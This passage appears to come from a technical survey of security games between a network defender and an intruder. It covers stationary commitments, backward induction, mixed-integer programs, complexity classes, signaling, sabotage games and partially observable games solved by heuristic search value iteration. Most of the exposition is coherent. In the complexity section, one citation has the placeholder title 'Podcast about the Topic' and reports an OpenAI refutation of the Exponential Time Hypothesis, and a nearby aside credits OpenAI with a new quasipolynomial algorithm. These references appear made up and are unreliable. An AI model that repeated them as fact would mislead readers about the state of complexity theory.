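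Bucarey and colleagues also study games in which only the leader's actions affect the next state. The follower then has no reason to look ahead, because under a stationary policy its current action doesn't affect future play. They prove that in such games the fixed point exists, value iteration finds it, and it is the best stationary commitment. But it may be far worse than a commitment with memory. Conitzer's counterexample belongs to this class, since play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 whatever the players do, and the defender loses the backups under the best stationary commitment.

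Backward induction always finishes on acyclic games, which never return to a state they have left, so modellers can mistake its result for the defender's best commitment. A game is acyclic if it has a deadline and the state includes the number of periods left, or if it is played on an attack graph without loops and the intruder never loses a position already gained. Bucarey and colleagues prove that the recursion always has a fixed point in an acyclic game, but they do not prove that a best stationary commitment exists or that the fixed point is one. The backup example with a recorded wipe and a legal fee is acyclic, and backward induction costs the defender 100 there.

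### Two models that use the recursion knowingly

Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, choose the feedback solution and state that it is not a commitment to a whole policy. In each period of their game, a defender spreads guards over the surviving assets, and the attacker sees the coverage probabilities and strikes one asset, destroying it if it is unguarded. The defender then makes a new commitment for the remaining assets. Iqbal et al. show that each stage game has the form of an ordinary one-shot security game.

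Their example has three assets, two periods and one guard, with no discounting. In a single-period game, the defender covers the assets with probabilities 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. In the two-period game, it covers them in the first period with probabilities 0, 0.45 and 0.45. It gives no protection to the asset it would cover most in a single period, and a tenth of the guard's capacity goes unused.

Covering asset 1 would make a strike on it more attractive to the attacker. If the attacker destroys asset 1, it gets 1 now but then faces only the two well-defended assets, where it expects −1.5, for a total of −0.5. If a guard saves asset 1, the attacker gets nothing now but expects 0.62 in the last period, because all three assets are still standing.

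This result depends on an attacker who must strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues show that the effect disappears from the example if the attacker may pass, and they found no case of it in several thousand random games of the same size with this option. A network intruder can always wait, so the result should not be carried over to network intrusion. The method is more general than the example, but it still requires solving a stage game for every set of surviving assets in every period, or about 31 million games for twenty assets and thirty periods. A defender who could commit to all periods at once would do at least as well as under this solution, since they could announce the same policy.

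In moving target defense, the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, use the configuration as the state. For example, a mobile app written in one of three languages for one of two operating systems has up to six configurations. The defender commits to the probability of switching from each configuration to every other, and to how long it waits before the next switch. Switching costs money, but waiting longer gives the attacker more time. If the defender waits eight hours and an attack takes five, the attacker controls the system for three hours.

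The attacker chooses an attack at the start of each spell, knowing the policy and the previous configuration but not the current one. Only the defender's choices determine the next configuration, so the attacker's best long-run plan is to choose the best attack for each spell separately. Short-sighted behavior therefore follows from this model, whereas other work often assumes it for convenience. It would no longer follow if an intruder could keep a foothold through a switch, because the current attack would then affect the next state.

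The defender's remaining problem is a semi-Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions varies. Li and colleagues divide the cost of each interval between decisions by its length and adjust the switching probabilities to match, which gives an ordinary process with equal periods and the same optimal policy. Value iteration then finds a policy whose average cost is as close as they like to the lowest achievable with the waiting times on the solver's grid. Each update requires solving a small leader-follower problem for every configuration and waiting time.

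A policy with memory could in principle deter attacks in such a game, as in the backup example. But Li and colleagues assume that the defender usually cannot tell whether an attack has succeeded, so it usually cannot make punishment depend on success.

### Computing the best stationary commitment directly

After withdrawing their theorem, Vorobeychik and Singh still restrict the defender to stationary policies, because a policy that depends on the whole history may not even have a finite description. If the defender's policy $\pi$ is stationary, the attacker faces a Markov decision process and has a best response $\varphi$ that picks one action in each state. They look for both at once, along with the values $V_D$ and $V_A$ of every state. With $\mu(s)$ the probability of starting in state $s$, the program is

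$$\text{maximize } \sum_s \mu(s)\, V_D(s)$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and attacker action $a$,

$$0 \le V_A(s) - Q_A(s,\pi,a) \le (1 - \varphi(a \mid s))\, Z$$

$$V_D(s) - Q_D(s,\pi,a) \le (1 - \varphi(a \mid s))\, Z$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_D$ are the players' payoffs from action $a$, including the discounted value of the next state, $\varphi(a \mid s)$ is 1 for the action the attacker takes and 0 for the others, and $Z$ is a very large number. The attacker's value must be at least the payoff from any action and equal to the payoff from the chosen action. $Z$ makes the upper limits irrelevant for every other action. Because the program solves for all states together, it accounts for how the defender's policy changes the attacker's future payoffs, which the recursion leaves out.

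When no policy is best from every state, the program finds one that is best for the given starting probabilities. Bucarey and colleagues saw this in the mail server game at a discount factor of 1/8. With a hundred times more weight on the mail server, the program stocked the honeypot, and with the weights reversed it left the honeypot empty.

The program is hard to solve because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore restrict the defender to a fixed set of probabilities, for example 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Whether to use each one is a yes-or-no decision, and linear inequalities can express the product of such a decision and a value. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

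On 100 random games with two actions per player, the approximate program with five allowed probabilities was much faster than the exact one:

| States | Exact program | Approximate program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 375 seconds, defender gets 9.83 | 5.3 seconds, defender gets 10.16 |
| 6 | 1,964 seconds, defender gets 9.64 | 24.9 seconds, defender gets 11.26 |

The approximation also gave better policies, because the solver for the exact program can stop at a solution that is only locally best. That solver found no feasible solution in a fifth of the games. Both programs took about five times longer with one more state. At that rate, the approximate program would take more than three hours for ten states.

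Vorobeychik and Singh bound the loss from rounding by

$$\varepsilon \cdot \max_a \sum_d |u_D(d,a)|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between any probability and the nearest allowed one, and $u_D(d,a)$ is the defender's payoff when it follows the complete plan $d$ and the attacker follows $a$. With the five probabilities above, $\varepsilon$ is 1/8. The sum makes the bound loose. Six states with two actions each have 64 complete plans, so if the payoffs are around 10 the bound allows a loss of about 80.

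The bound can also fail, because the proof assumes that the attacker responds the same way to some allowed strategy near the best one. Suppose a defender watches server A with probability $p$ and server B otherwise, and the intruder expects $0.4 - p$ from attacking A, $p - 0.45$ from attacking B and 0 from staying away. The intruder stays away only if $p$ is between 0.40 and 0.45. If the defender loses 100 in an attack, it loses nothing with the best commitment, and under the bound it should lose at most 25 with an allowed one. But none of the five allowed probabilities is between 0.40 and 0.45, so the intruder attacks and the defender loses 100. Steps of 0.05 would solve this example. In general the grid has to be finer than the narrowest range of probabilities that deters the attacker, and the defender does not know that range before solving the game.

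## Can any exact method avoid the cost?

Some of these games have faster exact methods than backward induction, but for others complexity theory gives good reasons to expect none. In complexity theory, a method is fast if its running time is polynomial in the size of its input. A problem is hard for a class of problems if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PPAD contains search problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

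Most results about stochastic games assume an input that lists every state and action. The length of that list is exponential in the size of the network, so a method that runs in time polynomial in the list's length helps only if the list is short enough to write down.

| What the modeller wants | Difficulty, measured against the listed game |
|---|---|
| Values of a zero-sum game with a fixed discount factor | polynomial |
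| Values of a zero-sum game with alternating moves and no discounting | quasipolynomial, which is somewhat slower |
| Approximate equilibrium of a general-sum game with alternating moves, in strategies that may change over time | polynomial |
| Equilibrium of a general-sum game in stationary strategies | PPAD-complete |
| Best commitment in a general-sum game | NP-hard |
| Best commitment if the defender can also send signals, with alternating moves and a deadline | polynomial |

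### Zero-sum games

With a fixed discount factor, value iteration approximates the values in polynomial time even if the players move simultaneously, because the number of sweeps does not depend on the number of states. Exact solutions are harder because the values may be irrational, but a defender has little use for that much precision. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information*, note that finding exactly optimal strategies is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

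If the players alternate, neither needs to randomize, and exact solutions are easier to compute. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a 2013 proof that strategy iteration (also called policy iteration) takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The bound on its running time grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$, so the guarantee weakens as the players become more patient.

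A simple stochastic game has alternating moves, chance and no discounting. One player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it, as in an intrusion without a deadline. Hansen and Nie still called the exact difficulty of these games an open problem in October 2025. A year later, OpenAI published a deterministic algorithm that solves a broader class of games in $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the input in bits. This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that when it is written as a power of $L$, the exponent grows only with $\log L$.

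The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. For an input of a million bits, $\log_2 L$ is about 20, so the bound is about $2^{400}$ steps even if the hidden constant is 1. Practical solvers use other methods. *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) compares three of them: value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming.

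Lu and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for games with a fixed number $k$ of random positions, where chance decides the next move. It removes these positions one at a time, replacing each with an end point of unknown value $x$ and solving the simpler game with $x$ as a symbol. Whenever a step depends on whether $x$ is above or below some number, the algorithm solves the simpler game again with that number in place of $x$, and the result shows which side the true value is on.

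If solving the simpler game takes $T$ steps, this procedure can take about $T^2$, because each step may require another full solution. Each random position doubles the exponent, so a game graph of size $N$ with $k$ random positions takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ time, which is polynomial when there are none. In most intrusion models, nearly every exploit can fail, so there is about one random position for each pair of state and exploit. The algorithm suits models in which the intruder's stolen credentials always work and luck matters at only one or two points.

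### Equilibria of general-sum games

Every discounted general-sum game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, but finding one is hard. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows easily because a game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is a one-shot game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is already PPAD-complete.

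Deng and colleagues show that more states do not put the problem in a harder class. They construct a function that takes the players' strategies and moves some probability towards any action that would do better. The equilibria are exactly the strategies that this function leaves unchanged, and finding such strategies approximately is a problem in PPAD.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is also hard. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some constant error, even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. In their proof, one player chooses between two actions in each state, and the probability of one action represents a number. The payoffs link these numbers like gates in a circuit, so an equilibrium gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding such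 values is PPAD-hard.

A mediator does not help either. Finding a stationary solution is PPAD-hard even if the only requirement is that no player gains by ignoring the mediator from the start.

Hansen and Nie prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player games with alternating moves. If the numbers in such a game are rational, it always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, which a computer can write down exactly. With three players, such as an intruder, a company and its insurer, a game may have only stationary equilibria with irrational probabilities. They also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for any error below about 0.0006. Their proof does not cover larger errors, such as 0.01.

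Letting the strategies change over time makes approximation easier. Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ periods and use backward induction. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 46 periods, and everything later is worth at most 1% of the largest possible payoff. If the players take turns, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. So even in the games of Zinkevich and colleagues, where value iteration never converges, the actions from a long enough run form an approximate equilibrium if the players use them in order from the last sweep to the first. With simultaneous moves, each stage game may be PPAD-hard to solve unless there is a mediator.

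### The best commitment

A defender who commits first wants the best policy for itself, and finding that is harder. Letchford and colleagues classify the problem by how much of the past the defender's policy can use, and by whether the defender can send signals, which are messages that recommend an action to the attacker. Their results hold for any discount factor above 0:

| The defender remembers | Without signals | With signals |
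|---|---|---|
| Only the current state | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of past periods | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Everything | NP-hard | polynomial-time approximation |

The proof for a defender without memory uses 3SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition looks like "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true". The game moves at random to one condition and can move from there to one of its variables, where the defender's policy sets the value. The defender's expected payoff can reach 1 only if some setting of the variables satisfies every condition, so a fast method for finding the best policy would also solve 3SAT quickly.

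A defender who remembered the whole game could set a variable to true after one condition and to false after another, so the game would no longer encode the puzzle. A defender who remembers only the last few periods can't do this if we insert that many empty periods before each variable.

For the case with full memory, Letchford and colleagues instead use the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The example below uses their structure with an invented story and numbers.

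An intruder can abandon its campaign, at a loss of 10, or continue to one of three machines chosen at random. On each machine, it can take a piece of bait or move on. Taking the bait gives the defender evidence and lowers the intruder's payoff. If the intruder moves on, the defender can let it go or expose it. Exposure lowers the intruder's payoff by as much as taking the bait does, but gives the defender nothing.

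| Machine | Value of the evidence to the defender | Cost to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

The numbers already include the one-in-three chance of landing on each machine, so one can add them up.

1. Suppose the defender commits to exposing the intruder on machine A. The intruder then loses the same amount whether it takes the bait or moves on, so it takes the bait if ties go in the defender's favor.
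2. Without that threat, the intruder moves on and the defender gets nothing. A threat that the defender carries out half the time also fails, because moving on then costs the intruder only half as much as the bait.
3. The defender therefore has to choose a set of machines on which to make the threat. If the costs on those machines add up to more than 10, the intruder abandons the campaign at the start and the defender gets no evidence.

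A threat on machine A alone gives the defender 10 units of evidence. Threats on A and B would cost the intruder 11, so it would abandon the campaign. Threats on B and C cost it exactly 10 and give the defender 14, the best possible result, even though A offers the most evidence per unit of cost. Any knapsack problem can be written this way, with its weights as the intruder's costs, its values as the evidence, and its limit as the cost of giving up. Finding the best commitment is therefore NP-hard, because a fast method for it would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

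This game has few states, alternating moves and a deadline. Each state can be reached in only one way, so storing the values of solved states saves no work. Backward induction cannot be used to choose whether to make the threat on A separately from B and C, because all the threats count towards the same limit.

Good approximations are still possible. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for games like this one, with alternating moves, chance and a finite tree of possible plays. The method approximates the best commitment to within any chosen error, in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the inverse of the error.

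NP-hardness does not determine exactly how slow the best method must be. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Lower bounds that depend on that hypothesis no longer hold, but the proofs of Letchford and colleagues are unaffected because they do not use it.

### Signals to the attacker

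In a one-shot game with two players, the leader gains nothing by sending signals. After each possible message, the follower faces some mix of the leader's actions, and the leader could do at least as well by committing to the best of these mixes for itself. Letchford and colleagues show that signals can help when the follower has to make a decision before the message arrives.

In a security version of their example, an intruder can sell its foothold for 1, which leaves the defender with nothing, or go deeper into the network, where there are two servers. The defender either puts a decoy on server 1 or leaves harmless but saleable data on server 2. The payoffs there are as follows, with the defender's first and no discounting:

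| | Intruder opens server 1 | Intruder opens server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoy on server 1** | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **Data on server 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without signals, the intruder opens server 1 only if the defender uses the decoy at least 95% of the time. Going deeper is then worth at most 0.1 to the intruder, so it sells the foothold instead. If the defender uses the decoy less often, the intruder opens server 2. The defender gets 0 in both cases.

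Now suppose the defender uses the decoy with probability 10/19, about 53%, and, once the intruder has gone deeper, tells it which server to open. Following the advice is the intruder's best choice each time. Before it knows the advice, the intruder expects $0.1 \times 10/19 + 2 \times 9/19 = 1$, as much as from selling the foothold, so it is willing to go on. The defender then gets about 1.05. The advice has to come after the intruder goes deeper, because an intruder who knew it would be "server 1" would sell.

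Signals also make the best commitment easier to compute. With a signal, the defender can choose at random between two outcomes and tell the intruder which one it chose, so it can achieve any weighted average of their payoffs. The possible payoff pairs in a state therefore form a convex set. The solver needs only the border of this set, which gives the most the defender can get for each payoff it promises the intruder. Backward induction can work with these borders instead of single values.

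Letchford and colleagues do this for games without a fixed end. For each state, they start with a set of payoff pairs that is too large and repeatedly use linear programs to remove pairs the follower would not accept. The method slightly changes an earlier algorithm for correlated equilibria, which also removed pairs the leader would not accept. In their tests on random games, the running time grew in proportion to the number of states and the number of joint actions. The average benefit of commitment, compared with being able to choose the equilibrium, shrank as the discount factor rose, because players in a long game can make credible threats without commitment.

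For finite games written as trees, Bošanský and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, even with chance and simultaneous moves, if the leader can send signals recommending moves to the follower. If the follower ignores a recommendation, the leader minimizes the follower's payoff for the rest of the game. Without signals, either chance or simultaneous moves is enough to make the problem NP-hard.

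A tree can be much larger than the list of states. If an intruder can compromise 20 machines in any order, there are about a million sets of compromised machines but about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, and a tree has a separate branch for each order. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an exact method for games with alternating moves, chance and a deadline. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the list of states. The borders may have exponentially many corners, so instead of storing them, the method uses binary search to compute only the points it needs.

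In a network, a signal could be a login banner saying that the defender records the session, or a file that points to a particular server. The signal can sometimes be false, as long as it is reliable enough to be worth following. Signals are demanding to use, because the intruder has to know how often they are true, and the defender has to keep to that frequency and notice when the intruder ignores them. Even where signals are unrealistic, the solution with signals gives an upper limit on what any commitment without them can achieve, because a defender who can send signals can also choose not to.

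### Players who differ in patience

Shapley's result that commitment has no value in a zero-sum game assumes that both players discount the future equally. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies alternating-move games in which each payment is one player's gain and the other's loss, but the players have different discount factors.

In one of their examples, read here as an intrusion, the defender's discount factor is 0.9 and the intruder's is 0.1. The intruder can wait without loss or enter a server. If it enters, the defender either loses 1 to the intruder, which then returns to where it was, or traps it and gains 1 from it in every later period. After discounting, the endless trap is a loss of about 1.1 to the intruder and a gain of 10 to the defender. If the defender commits to letting the intruder win with probability 10/19, the intruder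 is just willing to enter, and the game is worth 6.6 to the defender. If the intruder has to commit first, it stays out and the defender gets 0.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best stationary commitment in these games is NP-complete, and that the problem remains NP-hard with more general strategies. But if the leader can pay the follower to follow the plan, the problem is no harder than an ordinary discounted game, as long as the two discount factors are not almost equal. In the example, a payment of 1/9 raises the defender's payoff from 6.6 to about 8.9. A defender can rarely pay an intruder directly, but might leave data worth stealing as bait.

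### Cutting the network while the intruder moves

A sabotage game starts from the network itself, so its difficulty is measured against the number of nodes. A traveler moves through a graph towards a target while a saboteur removes parts of the graph. In the original version, the saboteur cuts links. Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2023), in *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security*, let it disable nodes instead. In one of their scenarios the defender is the saboteur and the intruder is the traveler, who loses if it enters a disabled node. There is no chance in the game. They ask whether the intruder has a strategy that is certain to succeed, and how hard it is to find:

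| Nodes the defender can disable | Disabled nodes the intruder can see | Difficulty, measured against the network |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | all, none or only nearby ones | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed number | all | polynomial |
| A fixed number | none | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed number | only nearby ones | EXPTIME-complete |

If the intruder sees only nearby nodes, it has to plan for everything it might discover on the way, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete, like the long-horizon problem of Balaji and colleagues. Every exact method therefore takes exponential time on some networks.

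The defender's side of the problem is easier. Raju and colleagues argue that the defender should assume an intruder who sees or correctly guesses every disabled node. This is again the polynomial case if the number of nodes the defender can disable is fixed. The solver lists every combination of the players' positions, the disabled nodes and whose turn it is, then solves the game in time proportional to the number of these situations and the moves between them. With 50 nodes and at most three disabled, there are about 100 million situations. Allowing a fourth disabled node raises that to about 1.3 billion, and with no limit there are more than $10^{18}$.

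## What changes when the defender cannot see the attacker?

A defender rarely knows which machines an intruder controls. It sees alerts, many of them false, as they were at the government services organization.

A partially observable stochastic game adds such signals to the model. After each period, a player receives an observation, such as "alert" or "no alert", instead of learning the new state. If only the defender is uncertain, the transition rule becomes $P(o, s' \mid s, d, a)$, the probability that the defender observes $o$ and the game moves to $s'$. The defender's strategy can depend only on its own past actions and observations.

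### From an alert to a belief

The defender can summarize what it has observed in a belief, a probability for each possible state. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder holds a certain host. Its monitoring software raises an alert on 80% of days if the host is compromised and on 5% of days if it is clean. After an alert, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64$$

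After a day without an alert, the probability falls to 0.02/0.875, or about 2%. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same alert would raise the probability to only 1.6%, so nearly all alerts would be false alarms, which can overwhelm staff.

This calculation treats the 80% as a fixed property of the software, but in a game it depends on the intruder. If the intruder lies low on half of all days, and a quiet intruder triggers no more alerts than a clean host, the rate for a compromised host falls to 42.5%. The same alert then gives a probability of 49% instead of 64%. The defender therefore needs the attacker's strategy to interpret its own alerts. With $\pi_A(a \mid s)$ as the probability that the attacker plays $a$ in state $s$, the new belief after action $d$ and observation $o$ is

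$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s,a} b(s)\, \pi_A(a \mid s)\, P(o, s' \mid s, d, a)}{\sum_{s'',s,a} b(s)\, \pi_A(a \mid s)\, P(o, s'' \mid s, d, a)}$$

### Backward induction over beliefs

Suppose that wiping the host costs the defender 10, leaving an intruder on it costs 40, and this is the last period. If the probability of compromise is $b$, the defender gets $-10$ by wiping and $-40b$ by waiting, so its value is

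$$V(b) = \max(-10,\ -40b)$$

The defender should wipe the host if $b$ is above 0.25. The next section covers threshold policies like this one. One period earlier, $b = 0.10$ and the defender does not yet know whether there will be an alert. An alert has probability 0.125 and would raise $b$ to 0.64, where $V(0.64) = -10$. If there is no alert, $b$ falls to 0.023, where $V(0.023) = -0.91$. The expected value is therefore $0.125 \times (-10) + 0.875 \times (-0.91) = -2.05$, compared with $-4$ without monitoring.

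A different starting belief would need $V$ at two other points, so backward induction has to compute a value for every $b$ between 0 and 1. With three hosts that are each clean or compromised, there are eight states, and a belief is a list of eight probabilities. Even if each probability is rounded to a whole percentage, there are about 26 billion possible beliefs.

With one decision maker and a fixed end, the problem can be solved exactly, because the value is always the highest of finitely many straight lines, or planes if there are more than two states. The example has two lines, one for wiping and one for waiting. But each period can turn $n$ lines into as many as $|A| \cdot n^{|O|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|O|$ the number of observations. With four actions and two observations, one line becomes 4, then 64, then 16,384, and after four periods about a billion. Solvers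 can discard lines that are never the highest, but Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, say the exact method is still inefficient. They also point out that without a fixed end, several exact and approximate versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The problem gets worse if the intruder is uncertain too. An intruder who does not know whether anyone noticed its last move has to estimate how suspicious the defender is. The defender's best action depends on this estimate, so the defender needs a belief about the intruder's belief, and the intruder needs a belief about the defender's belief. Horák and colleagues explain that in general the players cannot avoid these nested beliefs, because the best action depends on them.

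A solver can avoid listing nested beliefs by working with whole histories of play, but the number of strategies then grows doubly exponentially with the number of periods. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) instead defines the value over probability distributions over what both players know, and shows that it is concave in one part of the distribution and convex in another. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) builds on properties of this kind to give the first heuristic search method of its type that provably gets within any chosen error of the solution when both sides are uncertain.

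The nesting also disappears if all observations are public, because each player can then work out the other's belief, although both still have private information. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský closely approximated the values of such games with hundreds of states.

### An attacker who sees everything

In a one-sided game, only the defender is uncertain about the state. The attacker knows the state and the defender's past actions and observations, and is uncertain only about the defender's current action. It can therefore compute the defender's belief exactly, which ends the nesting of beliefs about beliefs.

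Real intruders know less than a fully informed attacker, but a defender can rarely tell how much they have learned. In a zero-sum game, a strategy that guarantees the defender a certain payoff against a fully informed attacker guarantees at least as much against any other. The drawback is that the defender may put too much effort into guarding against knowledge the intruder does not have.

Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove that the value of such a game is a convex function of the defender's belief. Their argument has two steps:

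1. Fix a complete strategy for the defender. The attacker knows the true starting state, so it chooses its best reply separately for each one, and the defender's belief plays no part in that choice. The strategy is therefore worth a fixed amount $v(s)$ from each state, and $\sum_s b(s)\,v(s)$ on average, which is a straight line or plane in $b$.
2. The defender picks the strategy that is best for its belief. The value is thus the highest of many lines, and the highest of many lines is always convex.

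The first step fails if the attacker does not know the state, because its best reply then depends on probabilities too.

History matters only through the belief, so Shapley's recursion works with beliefs in place of states:

$$V(b) = \min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}[r_D] + \gamma \sum_{d,o} \Pr(d,o)\, V(b^{d,o}) \Bigr)$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the defender's mixed strategy in the current period, and $b^{d,o}$ is its belief after action $d$ and observation $o$. The update is a contraction, as in Shapley's games, so repeating it converges to the true values. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's strategy in the solution is also the best one for it to commit to.

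The attacker has to consider what its actions reveal. Suppose it has a password for either server A or server B, and the defender thinks both equally likely. In each of two periods, the attacker tries one server and the defender watches one. The attacker gains 1 each time it tries the server its password opens while the defender is watching the other. The defender sees which server the attacker tried, but not whether the password worked.

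An intruder who always tries the server its password opens succeeds half the time in the first period. The defender then knows which password the intruder has and watches that server, so the intruder's expected total is 0.5. If the intruder tries a random server first, it succeeds only a quarter of the time but reveals nothing about its password. It then tries the right server in the second period and succeeds half the time, for an expected total of 0.75, which is the value of the game.

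Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, call this problem information leakage. They study a version in which the defender moves first, using a strategy the attacker knows, and both players see each other's actions at the end of every period. They show that when the game has a fixed end, an approximate equilibrium exists in which the attacker gives up some reward now to earn more later.

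### Narrowing the gap where it matters

The recursion still has to cover infinitely many beliefs. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček avoid this by adapting heuristic search value iteration, a method for problems with one decision maker. The adapted method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and tightens them only at beliefs that matter for the starting point.

The lower bound is a set of lines, each giving the value of a defender strategy against the attacker's best reply. The first line is for a defender who chooses actions at random. The upper bound is a set of points. Since the game's value is convex in the defender's belief, it cannot lie above a straight line joining known upper bounds at two beliefs. The first points come from the version of the game in which the defender sees the state, because the extra information cannot hurt the defender in this game.

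In the host example, a defender who saw the state would get 0 if the host was clean and $-10$ if it was compromised. The straight line between these two values gives an upper bound of $-2.5$ at $b = 0.25$. Always wiping gives a lower bound of $-10$, so the gap is 7.5. Solving the decision at that belief gives the true value, $-10$. Adding the value at $b = 0.25$ to the upper bound makes it exact for every belief.

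The algorithm improves the bounds through repeated trials from the starting belief:

1. At the current belief, it solves the stage game with the lower bound as the future value, which gives a strategy for the attacker. Solving it with the upper bound gives one for the defender. Both are linear programs.
2. It computes the belief that would follow each defender action and observation, and moves to the one that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. This depends on how likely the belief is and how far its gap exceeds a tolerance.
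3. It stops when every next belief is within its tolerance, then goes back along the same path and adds a new line and a new point at each belief.

The tolerance grows with depth because discounting shrinks later errors. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a target gap of 1 at the start, a gap of about 13 is acceptable after 50 periods. After about 90 periods, a gap of 100 is acceptable, so if possible payoffs differ by at most 100, no trial needs to go much deeper.

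With one decision maker, the beliefs reachable from the start are fixed, but in a game the attacker can change its strategy slightly and lead the defender to a new belief very close to one the solver has already handled. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček tighten the tolerances a little, so that each improvement also settles all beliefs within a small distance. Only finitely many beliefs can lie at least that distance apart, so the algorithm always finishes. However, the number of such beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of states, so this argument does not guarantee that it finishes quickly.

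They scaled the payoffs so that game values lay within a range of 100, and stopped when the gap at the starting belief was at most 1:

| Game | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three guards at two checkpoint zones | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes |
| Two guards at two checkpoint zones | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours |
| Two pursuers on a 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 | 34,807 | 3.5 hours |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a game takes to solve. The game with two guards has a fifth as many states as the one with three but took almost eight times as long, because a single guard in the first zone is harder to coordinate with the other guard. In a third kind of game, a guard patrolled the nodes of a random graph and had a limited time to reach a node under attack. The solver finished every instance in under 12 minutes when the guard had three periods to respond. With four periods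 and 13 nodes, it finished only 60% of instances within 10 hours, though the gaps on the rest were small.

The 2023 journal version adds a way to turn the bounds into a playable strategy that guarantees the defender the value of the game minus the chosen error. Its largest games are about the same size, at roughly 4,500 states. Twelve machines, each either clean or compromised, already have 4,096 states.

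### A honeypot game on a network

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to lateral movement. The network is a graph without loops, and the intruder starts at the first node and tries to reach the last. In each period the intruder picks a route to the target from any node it holds, and the defender places a honeypot on one link. If the route avoids the honeypot, the intruder reaches the target and the game ends. If the route crosses the honeypot, the intruder incurs a higher cost for that link and the defender gets an alert. The intruder then keeps the nodes it has reached, including the one at the end of that link, and picks a new route. The defender tries to maximize the intruder's total cost.

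In their experiments, a link from node $i$ to node $j$ costs the intruder $j - i$, or $j(j-i)$ with a honeypot. With three nodes and all links present, the intruder can go straight from 1 to 3 or pass through 2, and either route costs 2. If the intruder knows where the honeypot is, it takes the other route. The defender's best mix puts the honeypot on the link from 1 to 2 with probability 0.6 and on the link from 1 to 3 otherwise, which raises the expected cost to 3.6. The defender never starts with the link from 2 to 3, because a honeypot there catches the intruder only as it reaches the target, while a honeypot on the link from 1 to 2 leaves the defender another chance to catch it.

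In this tiny network, the defender can work out from an alert exactly which nodes the intruder holds, but in a network of five nodes that may not be possible. An alert on the link from 3 to 4 shows that the intruder has been on node 3, but the intruder may have reached it directly or through node 2. The defender's belief therefore has to cover the possible sets of infected nodes. With $n$ nodes there are up to $2^{n-2} + 1$ states, or 32,769 for 17 nodes.

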